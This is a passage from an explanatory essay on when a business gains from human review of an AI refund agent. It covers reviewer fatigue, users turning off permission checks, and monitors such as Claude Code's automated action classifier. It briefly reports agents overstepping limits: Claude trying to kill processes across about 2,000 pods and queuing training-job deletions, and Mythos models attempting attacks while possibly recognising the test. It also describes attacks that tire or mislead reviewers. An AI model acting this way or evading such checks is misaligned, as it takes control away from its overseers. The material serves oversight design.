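On these figures, reviewing every small refund loses money even when the agent's performance has really declined. An agent that fails on 3% of refunds costs the retailer $180 a day, at $30 per mistake. Reviewing them all costs $400 a day and saves $108. A few days of full review may still be worthwhile after an alarm, because the retailer learns what is going wrong and whether it is spreading. It should stop once it has learned enough.

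Irreversible harm lowers the threshold because the retailer recovers nothing. If it gets back four in five misdirected parcels, the average loss on a $500 order is about $100 and the break-even rate is 3.3%, but it can't get back a disclosed address. The agent's record is also too short to show that disclosures happen less than once in 15,000 actions. That would take about 45,000 clean actions, or 225 days' work, so the retailer should rely on a ceiling or a limit built into the tool. The formula also treats one loss of $50,000 like a hundred losses of $500, which is wrong if the single loss would bankrupt the company.

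Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents using its models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and almost half were in software engineering, so a customer-service agent may have a higher share. But a retailer that can identify its agent's irreversible actions should have few enough to review them carefully.

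### What reviewers catch

The 60% in the example is close to the result of one short experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Some of the approvals were understandable, such as letting the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

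A larger experiment with coding agents, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), found far worse results. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. In the $500 example, that decline would raise the break-even failure rate from 2.4% to 8%.

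The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they were not working on their own projects. A clerk responsible for her employer's money might do better. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic published the results when it made an automated alternative the default, so it had a commercial interest in them.

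Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use, according to the same article. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so neither figure proves carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because people may reject a plan when they want something different. Still, users do push back when the agent asks about something they can judge.

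Approving an agent's requests may become a habit. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that long periods of oversight also erode the skills that oversight needs. They recommend rotating reviewers and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions.

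Reviewing more of an agent's actions can make it less safe if the reviewer tires. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. Sending 64% of 125 actions to that reviewer let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while sending all of them let through 57%. The result depends on an assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people, but it does show that full review isn't automatically the cautious choice.

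Showing people fewer requests may not be enough to make them read them. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules and then saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, against 40% for people who reviewed everything. The comparison is imperfect because Yan did not assign everyone in that group at random, and each person's rules determined which requests appeared. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected, although they had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later.

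### Bypassed controls and unreported mistakes

People who find approvals tedious often turn them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files involved actions that users had set the agent to approve automatically. Some of those users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. The reports are not a random sample, so they can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk.

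Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, so skipping approvals isn't always negligence. Anthropic's February study found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. The study doesn't show whether experienced users step in at the right moments.

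A clerk who can't turn off the approval requests might approve them in batches, or handle a refund through a colleague's account that has fewer checks. The demoted agent would then be unsupervised in practice. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar conflict at a company where engineers hated approving every step, but skipping permissions was too dangerous for the company to allow. One engineer built a prototype that sent only sensitive actions to a person.

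Automatic demotion also gives staff a reason not to report the agent's mistakes. If reporting one mistaken refund adds nearly seven hours of reviewing to the team's day, the clerk who notices it may correct it without telling anyone. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens with AI agents. To encourage reporting in aviation, the FAA usually waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation through a confidential system. The retailer could similarly promise to investigate reports of minor mistakes first, and to demote the agent only if the investigation finds a reason.

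### Updates that managers put off

Resetting the agent's record at every update makes it expensive to adopt a better version. Rebuilding a record of 3,000 clean refunds costs $6,000 at $2 a review. Suppose a new version cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, which prevents one $30 mistake a day. The retailer would need 200 days to recover the $6,000, and by then the supplier may have released another version. A manager who considers only these costs will postpone the update. If one day of supervised work is enough to restore the permission, the update costs $400, which the retailer recovers in two weeks.

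Postponing an update can also keep a less safe model in service. In AISI's replay of its July incident, Mythos 5.1 attempted far fewer attacks than Mythos 5, though perhaps partly because it recognised the test. A strict rule resetting autonomy after each update would have given users of Mythos 5 a reason to stay with it.

Demanding checks can also delay work well beyond the agent's own. During its security effort in spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Teams had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic thought the effort necessary, and it may have been, but a company should consider the delay before ordering a similar stop for a minor fault.

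### Giving up on a machine after seeing it err

A manager who has seen the agent make a mistake may hand its work to a clerk who makes more mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied this reaction in five experiments with a total of 2,367 participants. The task was to predict how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. In four of the experiments, participants first saw how a statistical model performed, how a human performed, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own but in one experiment somebody else's.

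The model was more accurate than people throughout, with people's errors 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Of the 741 participants who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better. Yet people who had seen both were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform. In the largest experiment, even among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a human's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one.

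Later work narrows the finding. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews studies that also found that people relied less on algorithms after seeing them make errors, perhaps because they had expected too much. Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025) found no sign that participants preferred human answers to economic questions over algorithmic ones. That experiment tested for a general dislike of algorithms, so it doesn't contradict the finding about visible mistakes.

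Aversion also seems reducible. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three experiments that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven experiments that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume algorithms can't learn from mistakes, and that evidence of learning reduces the aversion. That assumption may be correct for an agent with a fixed model, so the retailer should show its staff the repair and the retest before asking them to trust the agent again.

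A strong reaction to one mistake is sometimes justified. A failure soon after an update may mean the agent has changed, whereas the statistical model in the 2015 experiments stayed the same. After months of steady work, the same $30 mistake is much weaker evidence of a change. Before demoting the agent, the manager should compare its failure rate with the clerk's on the same kind of case, though many companies have probably never measured the clerk's rate.

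A scoring system can turn the reviewers' reaction into an automatic demotion. AWS caps an agent's safety score based on how often operators reject its proposals, so a 30% rejection rate caps the score at 70 out of 100. If one embarrassing refund makes clerks reject more proposals, the score can fall even though the agent's work is as good as before. Checking a sample of the rejections would reveal this.

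### The case for demoting quickly

The cost of a false demotion has a limit, and the cost of a missed fault may not. Full review costs the retailer $400 a day. If customers discover a trick that works on all twenty copies of the agent, they could take up to $20,000 in a day of 200 refunds at the $100 limit. With a clerk who catches 60% of the bad claims, a day of full review is worth its cost if the chance of such an attack is above

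$$\frac{400}{0.6 \times 20{,}000} \approx 3.3\%$$

A manager doesn't need to be nearly sure of a fault before acting, especially since a hijacked agent may issue more than 200 refunds a day. At 1,000 refunds an hour, it would pay out $25,000 in fifteen minutes, as much as full review costs over two months. Agents can do damage on this scale in other work too. Anthropic reports that during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its software). It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors, but an automated check stopped it.

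The break-even calculation is also biased towards leniency, because the record it relies on usually contains no rare disasters. If the retailer counts only the refund agent's ordinary mistakes, which cost an average of $0.30 per action, a clerk who catches 60% of them saves $0.18 per review, far less than the $2 the review costs. Including the one-in-10,000 chance of a $50,000 disclosure raises the saving to $3.18, which makes review worthwhile. A record of 3,000 actions would usually contain no such disclosure, so the retailer would probably decide against review when it should pay for it.

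Commercial pressure also discourages demotion. The team that wants refunds paid quickly often supplies the estimates of failure rate and loss. It sees the cost of reviewing every day, but nobody sees the disaster that a demotion prevented. Reviewers can also talk themselves out of a valid alarm, as some at Anthropic did with faulty training environments. Someone outside the team should therefore set the estimates and add an allowance for severe harms that haven't happened yet.

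These arguments justify AWS's rule of promoting slowly and demoting immediately when an agent falls below its safety minimum or someone discovers an attack on its instructions, but they don't justify leaving the agent demoted for weeks. Most of the saving comes from investigating quickly, since a false demotion costs $400 if a reviewer reverses it the next day and $6,000 if it lasts until the agent has rebuilt its whole record.

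### Responses that cost less than demotion

A spending limit reduces the possible loss while letting the agent keep working. Lowering the refund limit from $100 to $20 cuts the worst loss in a 200-refund day from $20,000 to $4,000. A day of full review is then justified only if the chance of an attack is at least about 17%, up from 3.3%. The clerk has to handle only refunds above $20. Anthropic's coding agent has a stricter limit on some actions. For example, its automated check is meant never to approve sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks.

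Delaying refunds gives the retailer time to cancel bad ones. If the software holds each refund for two days, about 400 are waiting at any time. If someone notices in that time that twenty customers have quoted the same invented approval, a clerk can cancel their refunds before any money is sent. Honest customers wait too, so the retailer might hold only large or unusual refunds. For actions other than payments, AWS records the state before each action so that operators can restore it. They can use the saved copy to correct a wrong address before the parcel ships, but neither a saved copy nor a payment delay helps once the agent has told a stranger where a customer lives.

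Reviewing a larger sample can catch more errors than full review if it keeps the reviewer alert. Suppose the agent makes six mistakes in 200 refunds. A tired clerk who reads all 200 and catches 10% of the mistakes finds 0.6 on average. A fresh clerk who reads 40 and catches 60% finds 0.72, for $80 instead of $400. These catch rates are assumptions, and the retailer should measure its own with planted errors. If payments are delayed, the clerk can also stop some of the mistaken refunds found in the sample.

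The retailer can improve a random sample by adding the riskiest cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human. It also describes Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. Part of the sample should stay random so that an attacker can't avoid review by making every claim look ordinary. Each request should also show what will happen and whether anyone can undo it, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests. "Pay $90 to this customer; recovery needs their consent" is easier to judge than the name of a software function.

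Blocking one action at a time is gentler still. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a second model checks risky actions. When that model blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. In Anthropic's early tests, the second model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which for the refund agent would mean about one needless retry a day. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In the later study with paid testers, it caught 89% of the dangerous commands.

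Anthropic says this check doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high. If a customer's message has taken over the refund agent, or the agent has disclosed someone's records, the retailer should still demote it at once. If it has started misjudging photographs of damaged headphones, a $20 limit on those claims and a larger sample will probably be enough.
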